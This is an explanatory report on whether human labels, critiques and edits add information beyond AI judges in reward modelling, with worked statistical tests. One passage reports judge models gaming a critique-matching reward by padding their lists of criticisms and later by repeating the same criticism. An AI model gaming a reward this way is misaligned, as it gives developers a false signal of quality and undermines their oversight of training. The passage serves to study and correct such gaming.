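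Suppose a user asks how to store leftover rice. One answer is "Put it in the fridge within an hour." A longer answer is "Leave the rice out overnight to cool. Then seal it in a box and put it in the fridge. Reheat it until it steams." The model prefers the longer answer, but following it is dangerous because bacteria can multiply in rice left out overnight and reheating may not destroy their toxins. The table lists four kinds of feedback on the longer answer.

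| Feedback | What the developer receives | What it reveals about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed label | The short answer is better. | Nothing |
| Human critique | "Don't leave rice out overnight. Reheating may not destroy the toxins. The rest is fine." | Where it is and why it matters |
| Human edit | "Leave the rice out for up to an hour to cool. Then seal it in a box and put it in the fridge. Reheat it until it steams." | Where it is and how to fix it |
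| Model's self-critique | "Clear and practical, but it could say how long the rice will keep." | Nothing, though the remark is true |

If the fault was equally likely to be in any of the longer answer's three sentences, pointing to the right one adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to what the label gives. The reversed label would also fit a rule that short answers are better. A reward model that learned this rule would rank the rice pair correctly but make mistakes on many other pairs.

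These extra bits describe the fault. If Y is only which of the two answers is better, a critique can add at most one bit about Y, and it adds nothing once a reliable label has identified the better answer. Critiques are worth their higher price if they help a judge on other pairs, for example if a judge that has learned why the rice advice was bad also catches the same mistake in advice about chicken. Comparing a judge trained on labels and critiques with one trained on the same labels alone, using new pairs, would test this.

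Most of the human critiques for such tests have come from HelpSteer3, a collection of datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries wrote critiques of two to ten sentences on model answers. Three to five people judged each answer. They could look things up online but not use language models, and those who judged science or code needed relevant qualifications. A companion dataset has preference labels with written reasons.

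### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train judges that write critiques, with a reward that depends only on whether the final choice matches the label. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the critiques were sound too. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare judges' critiques with human critiques of the same HelpSteer3 pairs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and chose correctly, its reasons failed to match the human critique 26 per cent of the time. The figure was 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a small model trained specifically as a judge.

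The same check on mathematics problems found almost no right answers with invalid reasoning. A problem has so many possible wrong answers that a faulty solution rarely arrives at the right one. A judge choosing between two options, however, would be right half the time by guessing. When a judge chose wrongly, its critique was almost always flawed.

One of the paper's examples compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The person prefers answer A because B has historical inaccuracies, such as attributing the revolution mainly to Louis XVI's weakness. The AI judge also prefers A, but it calls both answers factually correct and praises A's structure. The two labels agree on this pair, but the judge's reasoning could lead it to choose a false answer on another pair if that answer is better structured.

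In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that a judge's unsound reasons do harm in training. They compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that matched human labels about equally often (74.1 and 74.7 per cent on HelpSteer3). However, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct choices, against 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same smaller model. The reward rose in both runs, but only the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the other copy's scores collapsed. The judges differ in other ways too, so this one comparison can't prove that the unsound reasons caused the collapse, but it does show that the judges' label accuracy didn't predict it.

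### Using the human critique as an answer key

If a judge's reasons matter, a developer needs a way to check them, and asking another model whether the critique is sound would be inexpensive. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 HelpSteer3 pairs, each with a judge's critique they had marked as correct or incorrect. A checking model either assessed the critique on its own or compared its main points with those in the human critique.

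| Checking model | Right when assessing the critique alone | Right when comparing it with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

With the human critique as a reference, the checking model only has to compare the fault the judge found with the one the person found, instead of finding the fault itself. If Y is the soundness of the judge's critique, the human critique added information about Y that even the best checking model's own judgement lacked.

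The sample has only 49 critiques, and Gemini's improvement comes to nine of them. GPT-4o-mini's 27 per cent is also oddly low, well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. It may have approved nearly all the critiques when most were flawed. If so, rejecting every critique unread would have scored about 73 per cent, as high as Gemini scored alone. The researchers may also have read the human critiques before marking the cases, which would favour any method that uses those critiques. These problems don't cancel the gains for Gemini or GPT-5-mini, but a larger test with independent markers would be much more convincing.

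The method built on this result, RM-NLHF, gives a judge a reward of

- −1 if its output has the wrong format,
- 0 if its choice is wrong,
- 1 + λ · R_process if its choice is right.

R_process is 1 if the judge's main points are similar enough to the person's and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much the critique counts. Similarity is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the judge's points that the person also made and recall R is the share of the person's points that the judge made. Suppose the person makes two main points and the judge makes three, one of which matches. P is 1/3 and R is 1/2, so F1 is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the judge gets a reward of 1. If both of the person's points appear among the judge's three, F1 rises to 0.8, and with λ at 0.5 the reward is 1.5.

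Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs, all from HelpSteer3, had human critiques. For the rest, a second model learned to predict the reward, and the researchers kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. This step was important because, in a smaller experiment, rewarding critiques on half the pairs and only choices on the other half did worse than ignoring critiques. The two rewards probably conflicted.

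With the same pairs and settings, the critique reward raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 64.8 per cent, against 61.6 for training on labels alone, but the judge's seven scores average 63.4, so the gain is 1.8 or 1.9 points, not 3.2. The difference was larger when the researchers used each judge to train an answering model. According to four AI judges, the model trained with the critique-reward judge gave the better answer in 52 per cent of comparisons with the model trained with the label-only judge and the worse one in 39 per cent, even though its answers were shorter.

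The judges also learned to exploit the reward. When the reward depended on recall alone, they listed too many criticisms in order to match the person's points. Switching to F1 penalised this, but after longer training the judges began repeating the same criticism, and the researchers had to tell the matching model to check for repetition. Human critiques therefore don't protect against over-optimisation when a model decides what counts as a match.

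### Varying the critiques and holding the labels fixed

Nine months later, in *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to get more than a single number from each critique. Their training set has 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques, again from HelpSteer3. A strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a short rubric of specific claims about the two answers. For the rice pair, one claim might be "The longer answer wrongly advises leaving rice out overnight."

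A smaller model then learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and the two answers alone, so that it can produce them for the 48,000 pairs with no human critique. Another model, the verifier, compares the judge's critique with the rubric and marks each claim as matched, missing or incorrect, where incorrect means that the critique contradicts it. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect claims, the score is

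Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Suppose a rubric has four claims, and the critique matches two, omits one and contradicts one. The score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), about 0.57. If the critique had omitted the last claim instead of contradicting it, the score would have been 4/6, about 0.67, so contradicting a claim lowers the score more than omitting it. The judge's reward is 1 plus half this score for a right choice and 0 for a wrong choice, regardless of the critique.

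The rubric also helps when all eight of the judge's attempts at a pair pick the wrong answer. Their rewards are then equal, so the judge learns nothing from them. EnGRICH gives the judge one of its failed critiques, with the rubric and the verifier's marks, and prompts it to try again without showing it the right label. If the new attempt picks the right answer, it replaces the failed one. A reversed label alone can't help in this way, because a judge that knows the label can copy it.

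The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two base models.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| EnGRICH, rubric writer frozen after learning from human critiques | 66.2% | 66.7% |

EnGRICH gained about three points over training on labels alone. RM-NLHF gained almost nothing in this comparison, so the benefit depends heavily on how the training method uses critiques. The rubric writer normally keeps learning during training, partly from the human critiques and partly from which of the judge's choices matched the preference labels. Without that further learning (last row), nearly all the gain disappeared. The human critiques gave the rubric writer a starting point, but it needed many ordinary labels to turn that into better judging.

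In a separate test, Li and colleagues used 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques while keeping all 60,000 pairs and their labels the same. The judge's accuracy and the quality of its critiques improved as the number of human critiques rose, and even a small number helped.

This design helps test whether human feedback adds information. Datasets with human critiques often also have better labels or harder prompts than datasets without them, and either could explain a better judge. Every run here used the same pairs and labels, which rules out both explanations. Any improvement in the judge must have come from what accompanied the critiques.

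EnGRICH's runs with 0 and 12,000 human critiques also differ in how much help they got from a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max. In the 12,000-critique run, Qwen3.7-Max wrote a rubric from each critique and labelled examples for the verifier. In the run with no critiques, the rubric writer and verifier got none of this initial training. Separating the two effects would require a run in which Qwen3.7-Max writes rubrics for the same 12,000 pairs, given the labels but no human critiques. EnGRICH doesn't include that run. Its result is good evidence that written explanations add something to labels, but weaker evidence that people have to write them.

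### Agreement with a person is not soundness

Both methods reward a judge for giving the same reasons as a person, but a judge can be right for a reason that nobody wrote down. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows both this weakness and the value of human critiques. A user asked for adverts of at most 100 characters for a game named Tips that conveyed the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. An expert preferred answer B, noting that answer A left out the name, used hashtags and went over the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance.

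OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also preferred B, but o3-mini recovered none of the expert's points. It credited B with respecting the limit because B's heading was "Under 100 Characters", and it also credited the emoji. Relying on the heading is a real failure, since an answer over the limit could have the same one. The larger o3 checked the length and recovered three of the four points. It lost a quarter of its score for not objecting to the hashtags, but whether hashtags belong in an advert is a matter of taste.

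On a benchmark built from HelpSteer3, the best of 19 models recovered only about 40 per cent of the reasons people gave. Poor judgement surely explains some of the missing 60 per cent. Some of the missing reasons are like the hashtags, and some were missed because of the test's rules, which limited model judges to a fixed number of reasons, such as five, while people gave up to seven.

The choice of reference and matching rule also changes the results a lot. In *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro merged the human reviews of each pair into one reference explanation, then decided whether each judge's critique captured the main reason. By this measure, only 12.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices on HelpSteer3 had unsound reasons, less than half the 26 per cent in the earlier comparison. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of all the models tested, at 5.6 per cent. Its reasons may be the soundest,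 but it was also marking its own critiques against references it had worded itself.

Changing only the matching model seems to matter much less. When Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced a fairly weak one with DeepSeek-R1, the scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983). So models agree about whether two texts make the same point. A developer who wants to know whether the person's point was right still has to check a sample of the points directly, by counting the characters or running the code.

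Reliance on HelpSteer3 is another weakness. The judges also improved on other benchmarks, including ones for creative writing, so what they learned was not specific to one set of raters. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* warns that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit populations with different preferences. On matters of taste, there may be no single human critique to match. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* had three people annotate each of 350 creative-writing pairs and kept only the 207 on which all three agreed.

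Perhaps the most serious challenge to human critiques is that model-written ones also help. Lai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the correct label for each training pair and had it explain why that answer was better. It had human reviews to work from only for the HelpSteer3 pairs. They then trained judges with a reward that required both the right choice and a matching reason. With this reward, a 14-billion-parameter judge gave unsound reasons for 29 per cent of its correct choices, down from 47 per cent with label-only training. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 76.3 per cent on HelpSteer3 and from 88.1 to 92.0 per cent on another benchmark, RewardBench 2. An 8-billion-parameter judge gained less than a percentage point on either.

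A model that is told which answer is better can evidently often write a useful explanation, even if it would not have picked that answer unaided. This suggests a cheaper arrangement than buying human critiques for every pair. The developer pays for a label, has a strong model explain it, and asks a person for a critique only where the model's explanation looks weak. This would work badly on pairs like the rice example if the model, told that the short answer is better, gave concision as the reason. Paying a person to spot-check the explanations would catch this and cost less than paying someone to write them all.

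### Human edits and self-revisions

An edit provides more than a critique because it supplies the better text. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA sent critiques to a separate group of people, who rewrote 14,461 answers to address them. The company kept only the three critiques of each answer that agreed most closely, because outliers tended to be mistaken. It also left out answers that most critics had called perfect, since they had nothing to fix, and those most had called not helpful at all, since they needed writing from scratch.

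Some editors ignored the critiques and changed what they personally thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them slightly. *HelpSteer3* points out that deleting text is easier than writing it. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a person's edit improved an answer, just as they shouldn't assume that a model's revision did. NVIDIA paired the bad edits with good edits of the same answers and used the pairs as training data.

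NVIDIA then trained one model on the human critiques and another on the human edits, and used both models to improve the answers of Llama-3.1-Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model. For comparison, Nemotron also critiqued and revised its own answers. AI judges scored the results on AlpacaEval, which has mostly simple prompts, and Arena Hard, which has difficult ones.

| Arrangement | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard | Average length in characters |
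|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, unrevised | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| Self-critique and self-revision | 64.6 | 84.6 | 3,587 |
| Critic trained on human critiques, self-revision | 66.2 | 85.4 | 2,321 |
| Critic and editor both trained on human data | 62.8 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
| Editor trained on human edits, no critique | 67.4 | 84.5 | 2,534 |

On the hard prompts, the two models trained on human data did best, and self-revision was no better than leaving the answer unchanged. However, their 95 per cent intervals (85.5 to 88.7 and 83.1 to 85.8) overlap slightly. On the simple prompts, self-revision did better than the pair trained on human data. The clearest difference is in length. Nemotron's self-critiques were four to five times as long as the trained critic's and often suggested adding detail, so the revised answers grew by more than 60 per cent. The trained critic seems to have learned from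 people's critiques to write less and suggest fewer additions, as well as where to look for problems.

The last row also shows that, without a critique, the editor did best of all on simple prompts and worst on hard ones. General tidying is probably enough for a question about how the US states got their names, while the editor needs a critique that identifies what is wrong when the question is about how memory affects the performance of a cloud service. Models wrote every critique and revision in this table, so the comparison tests what models learned from people. A person working on the same answers might have done better or worse.

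*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies edits that people make because they need the text rather than for a wage, such as when a user asks for an email, fixes the draft and sends it. A careless edit hurts the user, so the developer can expect reasonable quality without paying anyone. The edit may also reflect the user's private wishes.

Each such edit gives the developer three training signals. The edited text is an example to imitate. The original draft and the edited text also form a preference pair, with the edited text marked as better. Finally, the researchers measure the amount of change by counting insertions, deletions and substitutions, and training can try to reduce that number. These signals fail in different circumstances. For example, somebody in a hurry may fix only the worst sentence of an email before sending it. Imitating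 the result would teach the model to write mediocre emails, but the preference pair would still be correct because the edit improved the draft.

Edit distance doesn't measure how serious a draft's errors are. In the rice example, changing "overnight" to "for up to an hour" alters a few words and removes a health risk, whereas a user who prefers British spelling and shorter paragraphs may alter half the text. By edit distance, the second draft is far worse. An unchanged draft has an edit distance of zero, whether it was perfect or the user gave up on it and started again elsewhere.

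Misra and colleagues handle the uncertainty by training a separate model on each signal, trying each model on new requests, and increasingly using the one whose drafts need the least editing. This did better than relying on any single signal across a range of settings. However, the users were simulated, each with a hidden preference chosen by the researchers. They applied their preferences consistently and never left a bad draft unedited for lack of time, as real users might. Trials with real users are needed to measure how much of the advantage remains.

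### Critics trained on results, and people who work with them

A model can also learn to write critiques without copying anyone's. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reward a critique according to whether it leads to a better answer. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the answering model makes five revisions from each. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares every revision with the original in both orders, which gives ten verdicts per critique. The critique's score is the average of these verdicts, with a win for the revision counting 1 and a tie 0.5. A critique with seven wins, two ties and one loss scores 0.8, and the critic learns to write more critiques like it.

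GPT-4 then compared revised answers with the originals on new prompts. When models revised their own answers, the revisions scored 72.6 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 critic, the score was 70.8 per cent before training and 81.1 per cent afterwards. Training the same critic on a model's opinion of which critique read better gave a score of only 72.3 per cent. So, at least for these models, a critique's effect was a much better guide to its value than another model's opinion of it. This fits the 49 annotated cases, where models were poor at assessing a critique without something to check it against.

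The critics trained on results used no human critiques, and they also raised accuracy on ten benchmarks with checkable answers, so the improvement went beyond higher scores from the judge. This method is worth trying before paying for human critiques of mathematics or code. It is less useful when the only evidence that an answer is better is another model's preference. If the judge scores longer answers higher, the critic will learn to recommend more detail. If the judge's scores don't reflect the danger of eating rice left out overnight, a critique that mentions it may not be rewarded.

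People can also write critiques with a model's help. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained in 2024 on errors that people had identified in code. Reviewers who used it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. The model was good at noticing possible faults, and people helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. Models have become much better at code since then, so the balance between the model's contribution and the reviewer's has probably shifted, but this way of dividing the work is still used.

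More recent projects divide the work differently. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, people wrote free-form critiques, and GPT-5 split them into separate points and dropped vague or repeated remarks. The researchers inspected 93 of these lists and found them faithful to the originals. EnGRICH used Qwen3.7-Max in a similar way. In both cases the model edits what a person has already decided, so it can't anchor the person's judgement.

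As with preference labels, a person can write a critique before seeing the model's. Each point then belongs to one of three groups: the person found it alone, accepted it from the model, or rejected it. Checking a sample from each group against tests or documents shows how often the person finds real faults that the model missed, and how often they accept faults that the model invented. In the rice example, the model's remark about how long the rice will keep would go in the accepted group, and the warning about leaving it out overnight would be the only point the developer could not have got from the model.

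## Testing on the same pairs whether human labels tell more than the model's

Before buying human labels in bulk, a developer can use a few hundred preference pairs to check whether the labels add information beyond the model's own judgement. The check doesn't require a training run.

### The test, step by step

1. Draw a random sample of the pairs that need labels. A public benchmark is a poor substitute, because its prompts differ from the developer's and the model may have seen its answers in training.
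2. Record the model's probability that answer A is better, averaged over both orders, and store it before anyone looks at a human label.
3. Have people label the same pairs without seeing the model's judgement.
4. Separate the pairs on which the person and the model agree from the disputed pairs. Audit a random sample of each, which means finding out from the outside criterion which answer is better.
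5. Compare how often the model is right in the two samples.

The audits usually take the most money or time, since they may need a panel of doctors or a month's wait for an outcome. About half of them should go to disputed pairs, even though these are usually rarer than undisputed ones, because the comparison between the two groups is imprecise if either is small.

Auditing only the disputed pairs saves money, but without the agreed pairs it can't show whether the model is less accurate than usual on the disputed ones. If the model is right on 63 per cent of the disputed pairs, for example, that could be its usual accuracy or far below it, so the figure alone is not a reason to stop paying people for labels.

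A developer also needs the outside criterion. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of the answers from the judge's bias towards a style of presentation. If a judge picks the longer answer in 70 per cent of pairs, longer answers may be better that often, or the judge may be biased towards length. A few trusted labels for each judge and task can distinguish these explanations. Among the fifteen judges the paper examined, cheap models had a strong bias towards length and frontier models had none, so a developer can't assume that one judge's result applies to another.

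### What to expect if human labels add nothing

The test's null hypothesis is that once the developer knows the model's judgement (M), the human label (H) does not help to predict the outside criterion (Y). Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) write this as Y ⊥ H | M in *Auditing for Human Expertise*.

Take all the pairs on which the model chose A with the same confidence, say 80 per cent. On some of them the person also chose A, and on the rest the person chose B. The null hypothesis implies that

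P(Y = A | M, H = A) = P(Y = A | M, H = B).

The left side is the model's accuracy on the agreed pairs, and the right side is its accuracy on the disputed ones. If human labels add nothing, the two are equal. If the model is right less often on the disputed pairs, a person's disagreement is a sign that the model may be wrong. If it is right more often there, the labels also carry information, but the developer would have to treat disagreement as a sign that the model may be right.

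Human labels can therefore add information even if people are wrong in most of their disagreements with the model. If the model is right on 80 per cent of pairs and a person disagrees with it at random, the person will be right in 20 per cent of those disagreements. Being right in 37 per cent is nearly twice what random disagreement would give.

Alur and colleagues found a case like this in a hospital's emergency department, where doctors decided whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors at identifying who needed admission. But among patients with similar inputs, the doctors' decisions still helped predict who needed it, so the doctors were using information the score lacked, perhaps from talking to the patient.

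The test has to compare agreed and disputed pairs on which the model gave the same verdict with the same confidence. Suppose the model favours the first answer, A, so that it is right on 70 per cent of the pairs where it chooses A and 90 per cent of those where it chooses B. A labeller who clicks B every time without reading will agree with every B verdict and disagree with every A verdict. The model will then be right on 90 per cent of agreed pairs and 70 per cent of disputed ones, a gap of 20 points, even though the labels carry no information about the answers. Comparing A verdicts only with A verdicts, and B only with B, removes the gap because neither group contains both agreed and disputed pairs.

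### An example with 600 audits

Suppose a developer has people label 1,000 pairs, and their labels match the model's on 620 and differ on 380. The developer then audits 300 pairs from each group. The model's label is correct on 271 of the audited pairs where the two agree (90.3 per cent) and on 190 of those where they differ (63.3 per cent), a gap of 27 points.

Some of the gap could be luck in which pairs the audit happened to include. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

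√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

which here comes to 3.3 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, either side, so the true gap is probably between 21 and 33 points. Random disagreement would almost never produce such a result.

How much the labels are worth depends on both the gap and how common disputes are. With disputes on 38 per cent of pairs, these results correspond to about 0.076 bits of added information per pair, close to the figure for the independent judge in the earlier example. At the same accuracies, but with disputes on only 10 per cent of pairs, the labels would add about 0.032 bits per pair.

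When the human and model labels disagreed, the model's was usually right. But the developer should check whether the human label is right in more than half of the disagreements on some kinds of prompts, because on those a single human label is enough to overturn the model's. It is best to choose the kinds of prompts before seeing the results, since one or two of twenty arbitrary groups will probably look unusual by chance.

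Detecting a small gap takes many more audits. With 100 pairs in each group, the interval in this example would extend 11 points either side of the estimate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point gap when the model is about 80 per cent accurate, a developer needs roughly 1,000 audits in each group. That is practical if each audit only involves running a program. If each pair takes an hour of expert time, as in the TASTE experiment on research proposals, even 600 audits would take 600 hours, and the developer may be able to detect only large gaps. A result of 3 points with an interval of 6 points either side doesn't show that the labels add nothing, because it is also consistent with a true gap of 8 points.

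### Comparing pairs about which the model was equally sure

The 27-point gap could still be misleading, because people may disagree with the model mainly on hard pairs, where its own confidence is already low. Roytburg and colleagues found the same problem in research on self-preference. The remedy is to group the audited pairs by the model's confidence and compare agreed with disputed pairs within each group.

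The table shows two imaginary datasets. Both have the same totals as the example, 271 of 300 and 190 of 300.

| Dataset and model's confidence | Right on agreed pairs | Right on disputed pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, high | 252 of 265 (95%) | 60 of 63 (95%) | 0 points |
| First dataset, low | 19 of 35 (54%) | 130 of 237 (55%) | −1 point |
| Second dataset, high | 162 of 170 (95%) | 88 of 120 (73%) | 22 points |
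| Second dataset, low | 109 of 130 (84%) | 102 of 180 (57%) | 27 points |

In the first dataset, people disagreed mostly on pairs where the model was unsure, and within each confidence band their disagreement didn't predict the model's mistakes. The developer would be paying for information already in the model's probabilities. In the second dataset, the gap remained in both bands, with intervals of plus or minus 9 to 10 points, so the labels add information that the model's confidence doesn't provide.

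Two bands are too coarse to separate near-guesses from fairly firm judgements, since a band from 50 to 80 per cent contains both, and people may dispute the near-guesses more. Alur and colleagues' test avoids bands by matching individual cases with nearly identical inputs to the algorithm.

A developer could match two preference pairs on which the model chose A with 80 per cent confidence, but the person chose A on one and B on the other. If the outside criterion also favours A on one and B on the other, the person got either both right or both wrong. Under the null hypothesis that the person's labels add no information to the model's, these two outcomes are equally likely. If the person got both right in 30 of 40 such matches, the chance of doing at least that well by luck would be about one in a thousand.

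Alur and colleagues compute this by repeatedly swapping the human labels at random within each match and counting how often the shuffled labels predict the truth as well as the real ones. They don't need to model how people decide. The method is exact only when the matched cases are identical in every input the algorithm had, and its false-alarm rate can rise as the matches get looser. A developer should therefore match pairs within a narrow range of confidence and discard those with no close partner.

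### The regression version

A regression can use every audited pair at its exact confidence. The developer fits two formulas that predict the outside criterion. One uses only the model's judgement, and the other adds the human label:

log-odds that A is better = a + b · m + c · h.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The variable m is the model's log-odds for A, and h is 1 if the person chose A and −1 if the person chose B. The constant a corrects for a bias towards one position, b corrects for overconfidence or underconfidence, and c is the weight of the human label. In the formula without the human label, c is zero.

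The independent judge from the earlier example, who was right on 70 per cent of pairs, would have a c of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. When the model is 80 per cent sure of A, m is 1.39. The log-odds rise to 2.23, a probability of 90 per cent, if the judge agrees, and fall to 0.54, or 63 per cent, if the judge disagrees. These probabilities match the earlier accuracies, but here they are predictions for single pairs.

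To see whether the human label helps, the developer compares the two formulas by log loss, the average of −log₂(probability given to the true answer), on pairs that were not used to fit them. Testing on separate pairs matters because an extra variable, even a coin flip, almost always improves the fit on the data used for fitting. The developer can divide the 600 audited pairs into ten parts, fit the formulas on nine, score them on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been scored. In the example, the loss would fall from about 0.72 to about 0.65 bits, and the difference of about 0.07 bits per pair estimates the information the human label adds.

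Because the audit sampled disputed pairs at a higher rate than agreed ones, each audited pair has to be weighted by the number of pairs it represents. In the example, 300 audited pairs represent 620 agreed pairs and another 300 represent 380 disputed pairs, so the weights are 2.07 and 1.27. Without these weights, the formula that uses only the model's judgement would be fitted to an unusually difficult set of pairs.

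The formula should also make full use of the model's judgement. If a judge that reports 99 per cent confidence is right only 85 per cent of the time, while its 70 per cent is accurate, a single multiplier b can't correct both. The human label may then seem informative only because it helps to correct the model's confidence, which a more flexible curve for m could do without human labels. The developer can also add the difference in the answers' lengths as a variable. If c falls to zero when length is included, the human labels were only adding a correction for length, which simple code could have made.

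Guo and colleagues describe a general form of this comparison that scores decisions instead of probabilities. They fit one predictor with the extra signal and one without, use each to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and average the difference in payoff. The same label can have value under log loss but none under a score that counts only wrong labels, so the developer should choose a score that reflects how the labels will be used. Guo and colleagues also recommend checking that the predictor's probabilities are accurate. They repeated their estimates with a linear model, boosted decision trees and a neural network to see whether the result depended on the method.

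The same comparison works for written critiques, because the extra signal can be free text, such as a radiologist's report. The developer would predict the criterion from the model's judgement and the human label, then add the critique. A second model would have to process the critique, and its own knowledge may affect the prediction. As a control, the developer should also run this second model on the two answers without the critique.

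### Giving the model another try

A positive result shows that human labels add information beyond the particular model judgement the developer recorded, but a better prompt or more computation might have added as much. Alur and colleagues make a similar distinction. If the test controls for every input an algorithm could use, a positive result suggests that people can add information beyond any algorithm with those inputs. If it controls only for one model's prediction, the result applies only to that model, used in that way.

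Prompts can make a large difference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested several ways of reducing bias in five AI judges from four companies, using 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Five combinations of judge and method gave statistically significant gains, from 4.5 percentage points for a Llama model to 11.5 for a Claude model. GPT-4o's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

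*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) had judges criticise their own verdicts for a particular bias and then decide again. On a test for bias towards longer answers, this raised the accuracy of Google's open model Gemma 4 from 76 to 92 per cent. On a test for deference to authority, just naming the bias in the prompt raised its accuracy from 51 to 75 per cent. Both tests use pairs designed to trigger the bias, so the gains on ordinary pairs are probably smaller.

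The developer can include these alternatives in the same regression. In the next table, which continues the invented example, a better prompt and several samples raise the judge's accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent.

| What the developer knows | Remaining uncertainty per pair |
|---|---|
| Quick model judgement | 0.722 bits |
| Quick model judgement and human label | 0.645 bits |
| Careful model judgement | 0.584 bits |
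| Careful model judgement and human label | 0.526 bits |

Having the model judge more carefully removes 0.138 bits, more than the human label did, and probably costs a few cents. But the human label still adds 0.058 bits to the careful judgement, because the table assumes that the person's mistakes remain independent of the model's. If people had been catching only careless mistakes that the careful judge no longer makes, the last two rows would be equal.

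Neither judge's accuracy can show which of these will happen because, as Amin and colleagues point out, a signal can become more accurate by capturing more of what the other signal already captures. The developer has to run the careful judge on the audited pairs and fit the regression again, which takes little extra work because the human labels and audits can be reused. Sampling one judgement many times is usually a weaker test of the human labels than using a new prompt, since samples from the same model share most of their errors. The comparison should also include a stronger model from another company, if the developer is allowed to use one.

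### Whether a model can replace one of the labellers

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, is the best-known statistical procedure for deciding whether to replace human labellers with a model, but a model can pass it while human labels still add information. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes the test, which is for tasks with no known right answer. It requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items, and their collective opinion is the standard.

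The developer sets aside one labeller at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees more with the remaining labellers. Suppose Ann and Ben prefer answer A, Carla prefers B, and the model prefers A. When the developer sets Carla aside, the model agrees with both remaining labellers and Carla agrees with neither, so the model wins. When the developer sets Ann aside, she and the model each agree with Ben but not Carla, and the tie counts as a win for both.

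Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_h the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if a t-test shows that

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε.

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people tested, after a correction for testing several people.

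If the model does at least as well as an expert on 80 of 100 items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 85, the expert is slightly better. The model still wins because the difference of 0.05 is far enough below the allowance of 0.2. So the model can pass when it is a little worse than people, provided it is sufficiently cheaper.

The model can also pass when people's labels would still add information. Suppose the independent judge has colleagues who are each right on 70 per cent of pairs, with independent errors. They would agree with one another on 58 per cent of pairs and with the model, which is right on 80 per cent, on 62 per cent. With enough items the model would pass even with no allowance, yet each person's label would still add 0.077 bits to the model's. The model can also fail when people's labels add nothing about correctness. If all the labellers choose the longer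 answer, they will agree perfectly and a model that judges correctness will fail, even though their labels may contain no information about correctness that the model lacks.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, none newer than 2024, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, where experts compared two chatbots' conversations, the task closest to preference labelling. GPT-4o with written reasoning did best there, beating 40 per cent of the experts on average. For a developer with only one expert, the paper describes a version of the test that compares how often the model and cheaper labellers match that expert, which helps in deciding who should label the remaining pairs.

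In preference datasets, different people usually label different pairs, so the original test often can't be used. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this by drawing three human labels for each item, replacing one at random with the model's, and comparing agreement before and after. It repeats this with resampled items and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model passes if the data show that the replacement lowers alpha by less than a tenth of the gap between the all-human alpha and 1.

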